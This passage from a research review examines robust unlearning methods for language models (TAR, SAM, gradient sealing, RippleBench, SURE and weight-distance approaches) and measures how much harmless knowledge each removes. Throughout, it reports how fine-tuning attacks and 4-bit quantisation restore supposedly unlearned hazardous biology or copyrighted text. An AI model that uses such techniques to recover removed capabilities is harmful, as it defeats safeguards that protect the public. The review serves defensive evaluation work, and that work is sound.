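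The attack weight matters even more. Compared with the initial safeguard alone, attack training with a weight of 1 lowered the WMDP-Bio score after attack by 21.7 points and raised MMLU by 2.8 points, evidently because the retain loss in the second stage repaired some of the damage from the first. Raising the weight to 4 lowered WMDP-Bio after attack by another 4.7 points, but it also lowered MMLU by 7.8 points. Most of TAR's robustness therefore came without a loss in MMLU. There are no MT-Bench scores for the weight-1 model, so it is unknown whether it also kept its fluency.

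### Does a broken model's low score show removal?

TAR's low score after attack must come from its training against fine-tuning, because incoherence alone doesn't make a model resistant. GradDiff's MT-Bench score of 0.13 is almost the same as TAR's, yet tampering raised GradDiff's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 0.67, close to the original model's. The GradDiff model had kept its knowledge of biology even though it produced gibberish.

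But a model that resists fine-tuning may still have the knowledge. In the version of TAR without the initial safeguard, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 47.3% before attack and averaged 35.5% after fine-tuning attacks meant to raise it. The model could clearly answer many of these questions before the attacks, and its low score afterwards reflects damage the attacks caused.

The training loss during an attack supports the same conclusion. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on biology texts for 1,000 steps, and its loss never fell below 7. A model would get that loss by guessing among about 1,100 equally likely tokens at every position. A model that knew English but had never studied biology would do much better, because grammar and context make many of the words in a biology paper easy to predict. TAR had therefore made the model unable to learn to predict this text, not just ignorant of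 biology like a filtered reference model.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when hazardous accuracy stays low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. They argue that this is the attacker's problem, since an attacker gains nothing from a ruined model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, which proposes a way to block harmful fine-tuning. They count an attack as successful only if the model gains the forbidden ability and stays useful.

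This is a reasonable standard for a defence, but it applies to damage that appears during an attack. The TAR model that Che and colleagues tested was incoherent before any attack, so the damage would affect legitimate users.

### SAM adds little to a large existing loss

SAM, which trains the model to withstand one worst-case step on its weights, causes a much smaller measured loss of general capability. Fan and colleagues added it to three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They don't report the original model's MMLU score alongside these results, so the third column below uses the score of about 0.58 from the paper that introduced WMDP.

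| Method | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU kept | WMDP-Bio before attack | After one pass on 60 forget examples | After three passes on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 58% | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.42 | 52% | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.43 | 55% | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GradDiff with SAM | 0.46 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.57 | 97% | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.57 | 97% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

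Plain NPO cut MMLU from about 0.58 to 0.44, and adding SAM lowered it to 0.42, so NPO accounts for 14 of the 16 points lost. SAM raised MMLU by 3 points with GradDiff and made no difference with RMU. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone can't explain gaps of 2 or 3 points. But Fan and colleagues searched over learning rates and loss weights for these methods, and slightly different settings could easily move MMLU this much in either direction. At most, these figures show that any additional MMLU loss from SAM is small.

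The other ways of smoothing the forget loss that Fan and colleagues tried with NPO had just as little effect on general capability. Their MMLU scores ranged from 0.41 for random smoothing to 0.46 for weight averaging, compared with 0.44 for plain NPO.

The choice of underlying unlearning method involves a larger tradeoff. RMU with SAM retained 15 more points on MMLU than NPO with SAM. But NPO with SAM scored 18 points lower on WMDP-Bio after an attack with three passes over 20 examples, and only 5 points lower after one pass over 60 examples. Whether the added robustness justifies the lost capability therefore depends on which attack the developer expects.

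Fan and colleagues repeated the test on MUSE, where the model has to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. They measured how much the model still knew about the texts it was meant to keep, on a scale from 0 to 100.

- For news, NPO lowered retained knowledge from 54.3 to 41.6, and adding SAM brought it to 42.6. After relearning, the model's word-for-word recall of the forgotten articles was 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it.
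- For the books, NPO lowered retained knowledge from 67.0 to 34.7, about half, and SAM left it at 35.5. Recall after relearning was 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it.

SAM reduces retained knowledge more as ρ, the size of the simulated attack, grows. On the books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut retained knowledge from 35.5 to 23.9, a substantial loss due to SAM itself, and brought little extra protection. Word-for-word recall after relearning fell from 58.4 to 53.0, but the model's ability to answer questions about the forgotten books rose slightly, from 38.3 to 40.5.

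Fan and colleagues measured general capability in their WMDP experiments with MMLU alone, so SAM's effect on fluency is unknown. This gap is especially serious for NPO, because a model unlearned with LLMU scored 45.2% on MMLU while its written answers were worthless, and NPO with SAM scores lower than that.

In a stricter test of SAM, Li, Wang and colleagues adjusted every unlearned model until it kept at least 95% of the original's usefulness, then fine-tuned each one on hazardous texts that the defender had not used. After 125 steps on Zephyr-7B-beta, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 36.4% for NPO and 38.5% for NPO with SAM. Cybersecurity accuracy was 31.1% and 35.6%, respectively. SAM therefore gave no added protection on either subject.

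Their attack was mild, however. It used a low learning rate and left plain RMU at 34.8%, whereas Che and colleagues brought RMU to 57% on another model in 16 steps or fewer. SAM did help in one of their other experiments, which tried to stop a 9-billion-parameter model from learning facts about invented authors. Measured by extraction strength, the model could reproduce 67% of the forbidden answers after the attack with NPO and 48% with SAM.

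### Can a hardened model still learn legitimate tasks?

People who download an open model often want to train it further. A method that makes the weights hard to change could prevent this, and MMLU and MT-Bench would not detect the problem because they test the model as released.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether TAR models can still learn new material by training two of them on economics texts. Accuracy on the MMLU economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in the model protected against biology and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the one protected against chemistry. Accuracy on hazardous questions hardly changed. This suggests that TAR models can learn something new, but the test did not include an undefended model for comparison. Some of the gain may also be recovery of lost ability, since TAR had lowered general MMLU scores by more than 11 points in both models.

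TAR restricts the data people can use for fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the model may perform poorly if that data includes forget-set material. Excluding such material would be easy for an economics department but might be hard for a biology laboratory.

*Not All Change Is Damage* investigates why hardening can interfere with learning. Defences of this kind simulate a relearning attack, which changes the weights by some amount Δ, and then train the model to keep the target suppressed after that change. To protect everything else, they also keep the model's predictions on retain texts close to those of a reference model:

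$$\min_{\phi}\;\ell_f(\theta_\phi+\Delta)+\lambda_R\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{reference}\,\|\,\theta_\phi+\Delta\big)$$

Here θ_φ is the model under training, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. Update-matched unlearning applies the same change, Δ, to the reference, which is therefore θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the unlearned model before the change. Any fine-tuning shifts predictions on retain texts, and most of that shift is ordinary learning. Applying Δ to both models cancels the shift they share, so the penalty covers only what the defence itself has changed. A reference fixed at θ₀ would penalise the whole shift, and the defence would learn to cancel the effects of training in general.

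The paper tests this on a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned them through GradDiff. Each version was fine-tuned on the AGNews dataset to sort news articles into four subjects. "Selection" in the table means choosing among saved checkpoints by how well they learn in short trials.

| Version | Recovery of forgotten facts after relearning | Retained knowledge | AGNews accuracy after fine-tuning |
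|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 93.5 | 86.7% |
| GradDiff | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.0% |
| Hardened, reference before the change, no selection | 25.6 | 92.5 | 76.2% |
| Hardened, reference before the change, with selection | 23.9 | 93.1 | 78.9% |
| Hardened, matched reference, no selection | 24.5 | 92.8 | 82.4% |
| Hardened, matched reference, with selection | 25.0 | 92.9 | 85.2% |

All four hardened models resist relearning about equally well, but their accuracy on the new task differs by up to nine points. GradDiff alone lowered that accuracy by 4.7 points. Hardening with the ordinary reference and no selection lowered it by another 5.9, while the full update-matched method recovered 3.1 of the 4.7 points. The version that learned the new task worst retained more knowledge than plain GradDiff, so it would have looked like an improvement in a standard release check.

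The gap widens as the hardening gets stronger. Tripling λ_R reduced recovery of the forgotten facts to about 10 with either reference, but AGNews accuracy dropped to 74.4% with the ordinary reference and stayed at 84.6% with the matched one.

Most of the AGNews accuracies in the paper's main comparison are exact multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 articles rather than the 7,600 the paper describes. If so, the three-point gain over GradDiff amounts to eight articles and could be chance. The nine-point gap between the best and worst hardened models amounts to 23 articles, which is less likely to be chance, and the same ordering appears with a second model and a second dataset.

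The same paper compares NPO with and without SAM. The two versions learned new tasks about equally well. After fine-tuning on AGNews, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.5% without SAM and 83.6% with it. SAM did not improve resistance to harmful relearning, and recovery was slightly higher with SAM (22.6) than without it (18.2).

But these rows are weak evidence, because they repeat the same score differences in a way that separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce. Adding SAM lowers retained knowledge by exactly 5.65 points and general usefulness by exactly 0.77 in all four combinations of model and dataset. On the dataset of invented authors, every forgetting and recovery score is exactly 0.68 higher for the second model than for the first, with or without SAM.

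Li, Wang and colleagues propose gradient sealing, which is meant to block learning only where it is needed for the forbidden subject. The method relies on gates inside the model that pass a signal u through the function SiLU(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). During fine-tuning, the update to a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.03 at u = −5, so the weights of a gate with a strongly negative input barely change.

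The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden texts and records which gates become more active. It then trains the original model to keep the inputs to those gates negative, suppress forbidden answers, and preserve ordinary ones.

To test whether sealed models can still learn harmless material, Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three of them, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on economics texts. After two passes through the texts, each model's prediction error was within 0.005 of an undefended model's, a difference of about half a percent in the probability given to a typical token. The sealed models started with higher errors, so they had already lost some capability when released, but fine-tuning closed nearly all of the gap. Unlike the TAR experiment, this one has an undefended control, although each result comes from a single run.

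Sealing may allow so much harmless learning partly because it blocks little. It reduced the average slope of the chosen gates by about 24% on forbidden texts and by 11% on retain texts. In the WMDP-Bio test, it held accuracy after the attack to 34.1%, barely below the 34.8% for plain RMU. On a 9-billion-parameter model, it failed when the attacker used facts the defender had not trained on. The model could then reproduce 93% of the forbidden answers, compared with 91% with no defence.

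A model may also need to unlearn more data after release, since new deletion requests can arrive. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that received a series of such requests. They found that later deletions worked progressively less well and that some earlier ones reversed, even though the classifiers were not shown the deleted images again.

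One explanation starts from a simple linear model. Unlearning by gradient ascent pushes the weights away from the forget data, and pushes harder as the predictions get worse. If successive requests push in overlapping directions, the effects multiply. When each request stretches the weights along a shared direction by at least a fraction ρ, n requests stretch them by a factor of at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ. With ρ at 0.05, that factor is 2.7 after 20 requests and 11.5 after 50. The model stays usable only if its weights stop moving in that direction, which weakens later deletions, or move back, which undoes earlier ones.

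The proof covers only the growth in the linear model, and a strong enough retain loss can prevent that growth. Shi and colleagues did not test language models or methods hardened against relearning. Hardening could plausibly make repeated deletion more difficult, because a later unlearning request also changes the weights, but this would need to be tested separately.

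## How much harmless science is lost along with the target?

A model can keep almost all of its MMLU score and still be of little use to a virologist, because virology is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects. If unlearning cut a model's virology accuracy from 50% to the 25% expected from guessing, its average across subjects would fall by 25/57, or 0.44 percentage points. Slight changes in a method's settings can move MMLU by more than that. The retained-MMLU scores that Tamirisa and colleagues report for TAR can't reflect such a loss, because they cover only subjects unrelated to the target.

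In Li and colleagues' 2024 tests, RMU largely spared college biology but sharply lowered scores in introductory virology and computer security. These MMLU scores are a crude measure of the loss, because the benchmark has only 166 virology questions, which gives a virology score a random error of about 4 points, and its subjects aren't ordered by how close they are to the targeted knowledge.

### Why some of the loss may be unavoidable

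Biology courses routinely teach how a virus enters a cell, how laboratories grow it and how its genome changes, but this knowledge is also relevant to hazardous work. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might rebuild a removed capability from such harmless facts. Fully removing the capability would then require removing some of those facts too. Developers who filter hazardous texts out of pretraining data face the same problem.

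Losing harmless science is a bigger problem for robust unlearning than for ordinary unlearning, because the target knowledge is easier to restore by retraining if the model still has all the harmless pieces related to it.

Other losses come from how training works and have little to do with the science. If two researchers' names often appear together in the training data, a gradient-based method may suppress both, even if their work is unrelated. A more precise method could in principle avoid this.

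### How RippleBench measures the spread of damage

Rinberg and colleagues measure how far the damage spreads from the target. They start from the accuracy that a model loses on a single topic c, which they call the knowledge-delta:

$$\Delta(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c)$$

U is the share of questions about the topic that a model answers correctly, θ is the original model and θ′ the unlearned one. The ripple effect at distance x is the average of this loss over all topics c′ at that distance from the target:

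$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\Delta(c')\big]$$

If three topics at the same distance lose 4, 6 and 11 points, the ripple effect at that distance is the average loss, 7 points. Calculating this average at every distance gives a curve. A developer removing a hazard would want a large loss at short distances and almost none at long ones, but the definition doesn't specify how quickly the curve should fall in between.

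An automatic pipeline in four stages produces the questions:

1. A language model assigns a Wikipedia-style topic to each WMDP-Bio question. A question about how anthrax produces its toxin, for example, gets the topic *Bacillus anthracis*.
2. A search system called WikiRAG represents every English Wikipedia article as a list of numbers, finds the 1,000 articles most similar to each topic, and ranks them.
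3. A language model extracts facts from each article and turns them into five questions with four choices each.
4. The original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the pipeline averages the losses at each distance.

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was the language model used in the first three stages. The 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions yielded 584 seed topics and 352,961 different questions. Each rank has at least about 2,600 questions, so the random error at a single rank is roughly 1 point.

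For the seed topic *Influenza B virus*, the ranking looks like this:

| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Enterovirus, rhinovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | European Sky Shield Initiative, lists of films |

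The same rank can mean different degrees of relatedness for different seeds. Influenza has so many related articles that the one ranked 400th can still be close, while the articles ranked near a sparsely covered subject are off topic by rank 50. Rinberg and colleagues therefore use the similarity score itself as the distance in their main results. Terms with several meanings are a problem for both measures. For example, the nearest neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange is a music album of the same name.

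Because the seeds' neighbourhoods overlap, the average question appears at about eight different distances. An article might be 300 places from smallpox but three from anthrax, and its loss then counts at both distances. This probably makes the damage appear to reach further than it does. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid this, but the team chose the simpler average.

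RippleBench doesn't separate harmless neighbours from dangerous ones either. The closest article to *2001 anthrax attacks* is *Anthrax weaponization*, which a developer may well want a model to forget. Most of the material should be harmless, though, since it comes from an encyclopaedia and the pipeline discarded 5,852 entries that Claude had refused to process.

To check the pipeline, the team ran four experiments on Amazon's crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk, and collected more than 5,200 responses from 61 workers. The experiments used a sample of the biosecurity questions and a parallel set on school subjects.

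- Asked which of two topics was closer to a seed, workers did no better than chance when both were distant. Broad bands of distance are therefore more meaningful than individual ranks.
- Workers answered the generated questions with and without the source facts. Without the facts, they got only 46–48% right.
- They matched article extracts to the right topic 85% of the time for biosecurity and 90% for school subjects. Guessing would give 25%.
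- They matched questions to the right topic 96% of the time for biosecurity and 85% for school subjects.

The workers weren't specialists, so the team gave them only the biosecurity questions that a language model had rated easy. The results support the general design, but errors in the more technical questions could have gone unnoticed.

### Losses near and far from the target

Rinberg and colleagues tested the eight methods from Che and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance from the target. All eight unlearned models lost the most accuracy near the target, and nearly all recovered as distance increased. The team published these results as charts without a table of values, so only the rough size of each loss is available.

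GradDiff and TAR did the most damage, scoring more than 25% below the original model near the target and well below it at all distances. ELM also lost accuracy near the target but recovered smoothly further away. RR, PB&J and RMU with LAT had more moderate losses near the target, and RR and PB&J lost almost no accuracy far from it.

RMU's accuracy fell steadily during training, while ELM's fell sharply and then partly recovered. Stopping early could therefore limit the damage from RMU but might increase the damage from ELM. Across the eight methods, stronger forgetting near the target usually came with larger losses further from it.

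Accuracy that stays low at every distance from the target is weak evidence of damage to neighbouring science in particular. The GradDiff and TAR models could barely write coherent text, and such models will do badly on questions about films as well as immunology. The loss specific to neighbouring science is the loss close to the target minus the loss far from it. ELM's curve is clearer evidence of this loss because its accuracy recovers with distance.

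The scores of badly damaged models are somewhat uncertain because the answer key is unbalanced. The correct answer is C for 44.1% of the questions, B for 37.6%, A for 10.2% and D for 8.1%, so a broken model that always chose the same letter could score anywhere from 8% to 44%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons with the original model, which answers the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change which letters the model tends to choose, and GradDiff and TAR may well have changed them.

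The team also applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. The loss curves were nearly identical across the four model families, which suggests that the pattern depends more on the method than on the model. But the detailed account of these runs lists ELM on all three added models, RMU only on Zephyr-7B, and TAR, the most robust of the eight methods, on none of them.

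### Do methods that resist tampering damage more of their surroundings?

RippleBench uses the 64 models that Che and colleagues released, eight checkpoints for each of the eight methods. However, the two papers' main results may not describe the same checkpoints. Che and colleagues report the checkpoint of each method that best balanced removal against usefulness. Rinberg and colleagues don't specify which checkpoint their main chart shows, but they plot the other team's WMDP-Bio scores beside their own curves, which suggests that the checkpoints are the same. TAR is the most doubtful case, because Che and colleagues chose from nine TAR models, and the ninth, made by TAR's developers, is not among the 64.

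Pairing the results also requires ranking the methods by how much neighbouring knowledge each one removes. An earlier and smaller version of *RippleBench* lists the methods on its main chart in the order PB&J, RR, ELM, RMU with LAT, RepNoise, RMU, TAR and GradDiff. That order matches the paper's written results at both ends, so it probably runs from least damage to most. The table compares it with the WMDP-Bio accuracy that tampering restored.

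| Method | Probable rank for neighbour loss (8 = most) | Described pattern | WMDP-Bio after worst tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PB&J | 1 | Moderate loss nearby, little far away | 0.64 |
| RR | 2 | Moderate loss nearby, little far away | 0.66 |
| ELM | 3 | Loss nearby, smooth recovery | 0.71 |
| RMU with LAT | 4 | Moderate loss nearby | 0.64 |
| RepNoise | 5 | Largest loss near the target | 0.65 |
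| RMU | 6 | Loss grows during training | 0.57 |
| TAR | 7 | Over 25% nearby, persists at all distances | 0.36 |
| GradDiff | 8 | Over 25% nearby, persists at all distances | 0.67 |

TAR and RMU resisted tampering best, and both probably rank among the three most damaging methods. GradDiff is an exception because it did the most damage, yet tampering restored nearly all of the model's hazardous knowledge. The rank correlation between neighbour loss and resistance is about 0.2 for all eight methods and about 0.6 without GradDiff. A correlation across eight methods would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

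GradDiff shows that heavy damage to neighbouring knowledge doesn't guarantee resistance to tampering. The eight data points can't show whether strong resistance requires such damage, because only TAR resisted strongly, and its broken fluency would have lowered its score on any subject. Testing this would require a method that resists tampering and leaves the model able to hold a conversation.

RMU with and without LAT is the only matched pair in the set. If the order is right, adding LAT reduced the loss of neighbouring harmless knowledge. But the LAT checkpoint also removed less of the hazardous knowledge, and weaker removal would by itself spare more of the harmless knowledge around it.

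The methods' probable order by neighbour loss is also close to their order by MMLU loss, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. The MMLU average is therefore a fair guide to which of these methods do the most damage, but it is much less useful for judging how large the damage is near the target.

### Damaging the neighbours while missing the concept

Accuracy fell much further on WMDP-Bio questions than on RippleBench questions about the same topics. All eight methods cut WMDP-Bio accuracy by 38 to 46 points from a starting score of 70%, but most caused noticeably smaller losses on RippleBench's closest questions. A model could therefore appear to have unlearned anthrax when tested on WMDP-Bio and still answer many other questions about it.

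Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings but leave the underlying concepts largely intact. They write that a model may have unlearned only "the exact items used during training". That can't be the whole explanation, because Che and colleagues trained on extracts from biology papers, not the WMDP-Bio questions.

The retain set may account for part of the gap. Che and colleagues used Wikipedia extracts to represent the knowledge to keep, and RippleBench's questions also come from Wikipedia. Training may have protected encyclopaedia-style facts about anthrax while removing the more technical content of research papers. If so, some of the gap is successful unlearning, since encyclopaedia facts are mostly harmless. RippleBench would also understate the damage to harmless science that appears mainly in papers and textbooks.

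The measured gap also depends on the distance scale. The earlier version of *RippleBench* measured distance by rank and found that forgetting depended more on whether a topic came from WMDP than on how close it was. Ranking stretches small differences between very similar articles, so the gap between the WMDP-Bio questions and their neighbours is substantially smaller, though still present, when similarity scores replace ranks.

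Unlearning can remove more than the knowledge it targets. *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, which uses unlearning to defend against prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, found that models could also lose harmful knowledge that the unlearning data had not covered. This helps defenders, but unlearning that spreads from one harmful subject to another may also spread to harmless ones.

### Spillover between scientific claims

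A cleaner test of wording would ask about the same fact in different ways. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan built such a test around claims from individual papers in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026). They wanted to correct models that had learned findings that later proved wrong, so one of their three datasets comes from retracted papers. The other two cover computer science and medicine. Together they contain 438 claims from 245 papers.

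The team wrote eight questions for each claim and split the questions that passed a quality check into two sets. They ran unlearning on one set and tested the model on both. If the model had lost the claim itself, its accuracy would fall on both sets. To measure spillover, they also asked the model about claims from the most similar paper that each target paper cites, and about background facts from the target paper that don't depend on the claim.

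The table gives four of their runs, on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Run | Questions used for unlearning | Same claims, other questions | Claims in cited papers | Background in same papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science, GradDiff | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 90.8 → 84.2 | 83.5 → 72.0 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
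| Llama, computer science, GradDiff | 77.6 → 37.9 | 93.7 → 88.8 | 86.0 → 65.5 | 83.3 → 73.2 | 64.7 → 60.9 |
| OLMo, retracted papers, GradDiff | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 87.9 → 80.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| Llama, medicine, NPO with retain loss | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 63.3 → 70.2 | 82.7 → 94.5 | 64.8 → 47.3 |

In the Llama run on computer science, accuracy fell by 21 points on claims from the cited papers, which the model was not meant to forget. It fell by only 5 points on the target claims when the questions were worded differently from those used in training. MMLU fell by 4 points, which would have given little warning of either the damage to neighbouring science or the limited forgetting of the target.

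The OLMo run on computer science shows the same narrow forgetting. Accuracy fell by 36 points on the questions used for unlearning and by 1 point on the others. For the retracted papers, forgetting did carry over to the other questions, where accuracy fell by 33 points, but accuracy on the cited papers' claims fell too, by 19 points.

NPO made the model forget the medical claims in both forms and raised its scores on the cited papers and the background facts, but its MMLU score fell by 17 points. The scores probably rose because the retain loss in these experiments can train on the same cited-paper claims and background facts that the test uses. A developer who put neighbouring knowledge in the retain set and then tested only that knowledge would have missed the MMLU drop, which was the largest.

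These are exact-match scores on a mix of question types, including true-or-false questions that a guesser would get right half the time, so above-chance retention can't be calculated without a breakdown by type. The methods are also ordinary, with no defence against relearning, so Paul and colleagues' results show the damage that a robust version of GradDiff or NPO might start from, but not how much more damage robustness would add.

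### Robust methods without a test on neighbouring science

RippleBench includes TAR, RMU with LAT, and RepNoise, but has no results for SAM, update-matched unlearning, gradient sealing or distillation into a noised copy of the model. Fan and colleagues' biology experiments with SAM used only MMLU to measure what the model retained. The tests of whether TAR models and sealed models can still learn harmless material used economics texts, which have little in common with biology.

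The closest available evidence for SAM comes from the Harry Potter part of MUSE. The forget set is the books and the retain set is a fan-written encyclopaedia about them, so the knowledge to keep is closely related to the knowledge to remove. NPO alone roughly halved the knowledge that was meant to be kept. Adding SAM at its usual setting made almost no further difference, but having SAM simulate a much larger attack did.

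It is unknown whether the same holds for virology or immunology. Running RippleBench on matched models with and without SAM would test this directly, and Rinberg and colleagues have released the necessary code and questions.

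## Does a larger weight change buy more robustness, and at what price?

Most unlearning methods keep the weight change small, because a small change does little damage to the rest of the model. But a small change may also be easy to undo. Researchers have tested this by rounding the weights of unlearned models and training those models further.

### Small changes can vanish when a model is rounded

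Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a step known as quantisation. A common method rounds each weight in a block to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. With N bits per weight, the rule is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.80, the step Δ between levels is 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. The table shows three invented weights from such a block.

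| Original weight | After unlearning | Original at 4 bits | Unlearned at 4 bits | Original at 8 bits | Unlearned at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3000 | 0.3375 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.3000 | 0.3625 |
| 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.3375 | 0.3625 |

With the step of 0.10 used here, 4-bit rounding undoes any change of 0.05 or less to a weight that starts exactly on a level. A weight near the boundary between two levels can cross it with a smaller change, but only a change of at least a full step is certain to survive rounding. If the starting weights are spread evenly between levels, a change of 0.02 survives in about one weight in five, where rounding enlarges it to 0.10.

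Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, were the first to show that quantization can undo unlearning. They point out that unlearning typically uses learning rates of about 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B was pretrained at up to 0.0003. The usual optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so 100 unlearning steps would move a weight by about 0.001 at most.

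The tests covered gradient ascent and NPO on both MUSE tasks, the news articles and the Harry Potter books. At full precision, models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and after 4-bit rounding they kept 83%. A model unlearned with one version of gradient ascent scored 13.0 for word-for-word recall of the books at full precision and 75.6 at 4 bits, which is 89% of the original model's 4-bit score of 85.3.

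Rounding to 8 bits changed little, as its smaller rounding step would suggest. Two more advanced 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, restored about as much forgotten knowledge as plain 4-bit rounding did. Rounding to 4 bits also repaired much of the damage from unlearning. In the same gradient-ascent model, the score on knowledge meant to be kept rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the original model's 50.5 at 4 bits. This suggests that rounding cancelled most of the unlearning update, including its side effects.

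### Making the change large enough to survive rounding

A higher learning rate is the obvious remedy, but it does more damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to limit the damage with SURE, a method that raises the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 but updates only the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients. The table gives their results for the books after 4-bit rounding. "Matching" means that the retain loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's, instead of training it on the retain texts directly.

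| Method | Word-for-word recall | Recall with SURE | Retained knowledge | Retained knowledge with SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 17.9 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent, matching | 75.6 | 16.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| NPO, retain training | 66.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO, matching | 70.9 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

SURE reduced recall of the books to about or below 13.6, the 4-bit score of a model that never saw them, but scores for retained knowledge also fell by 6 to 16 points. With GradDiff, SURE also reduced the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 35.1 to 0.2. This loss did not show up on MMLU because the original model scored only 28.7% there, barely above guessing. SURE was also very sensitive to its settings.

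Later results suggest that rounding threatens some kinds of unlearning but not others. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) repeated the 4-bit test with NPO and RMU in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study that first appeared in October 2025.

| Task and method | Forget score, full precision | Forget score, 4 bits | Retained score, full precision | Retained score, 4 bits |
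|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE books, NPO | 2.1 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 48.8 |
| MUSE books, RMU | 24.4 | 8.2 | 59.6 | 25.8 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| WMDP, RMU | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Rounding restored knowledge of the books in the NPO model, but it did not restore knowledge of hazardous biology in either model. RMU had a lower forget score on the books, but its retained knowledge also fell by more than half, so the lower score does not indicate better unlearning.

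Larger updates may partly explain the stability on WMDP, since the team searched learning rates up to five times the one MUSE uses. However, they don't report update sizes, and the tasks also differ because MUSE first trains the model on the texts it will later forget, while WMDP targets knowledge from pretraining.

The NPO model survived rounding, but its MMLU score of 0.46 is far below the 0.64 that Che and colleagues measured for the same model before unlearning. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, NPO again withstood rounding, with accuracy on hazardous questions at 0.36 before and after, and the model scored well on MMLU, at 0.72. But it solved none of the school-level maths problems in the GSM8K test, while the RMU version solved 90%.

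### The case for distance

Relearning is a different kind of perturbation, because further training can move weights in whatever direction restores the knowledge. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, proposed that models resist it better when unlearning has carried them further from their original weights. They measure update size as the L2 distance:

$$\|\theta_u-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

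Here θ₀ denotes the original weights and θ_u the weights after unlearning. The team used image classifiers small enough that they could also train a filtered reference model. In the main experiment, they tried to make a network with about 11 million weights forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They chose unusual pictures because a model can classify typical ones correctly without having seen them.

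The reference model classified about half of the forgotten pictures correctly, and further training on the retain set left that figure almost unchanged. Several unlearned models also scored about 50% at first, but further training on the retain set alone, which contains no forgotten pictures, raised their scores to nearly 100%. The models that recovered most had generally moved the least from their original weights.

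Siddiqui and colleagues then designed three methods to move the model away from its starting point:

- **Weight Distortion** adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Some distillation methods also begin by adding noise to every weight.
- **Weight Dist Reg** trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
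- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning** raises the loss at the midpoint between the old and new weights, so that a straight path between them passes through a region where the model performs badly.

The two methods that act directly on the weights resisted relearning best. Connectivity-based fine-tuning created the barrier but changed the weights less, and it resisted relearning less well on CIFAR-10. TAR, applied after another unlearning method, added no resistance and took about 9 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for the other methods.

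The next table compares Weight Distortion with "catastrophic forgetting", which trains on the retain set while shrinking the weights. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

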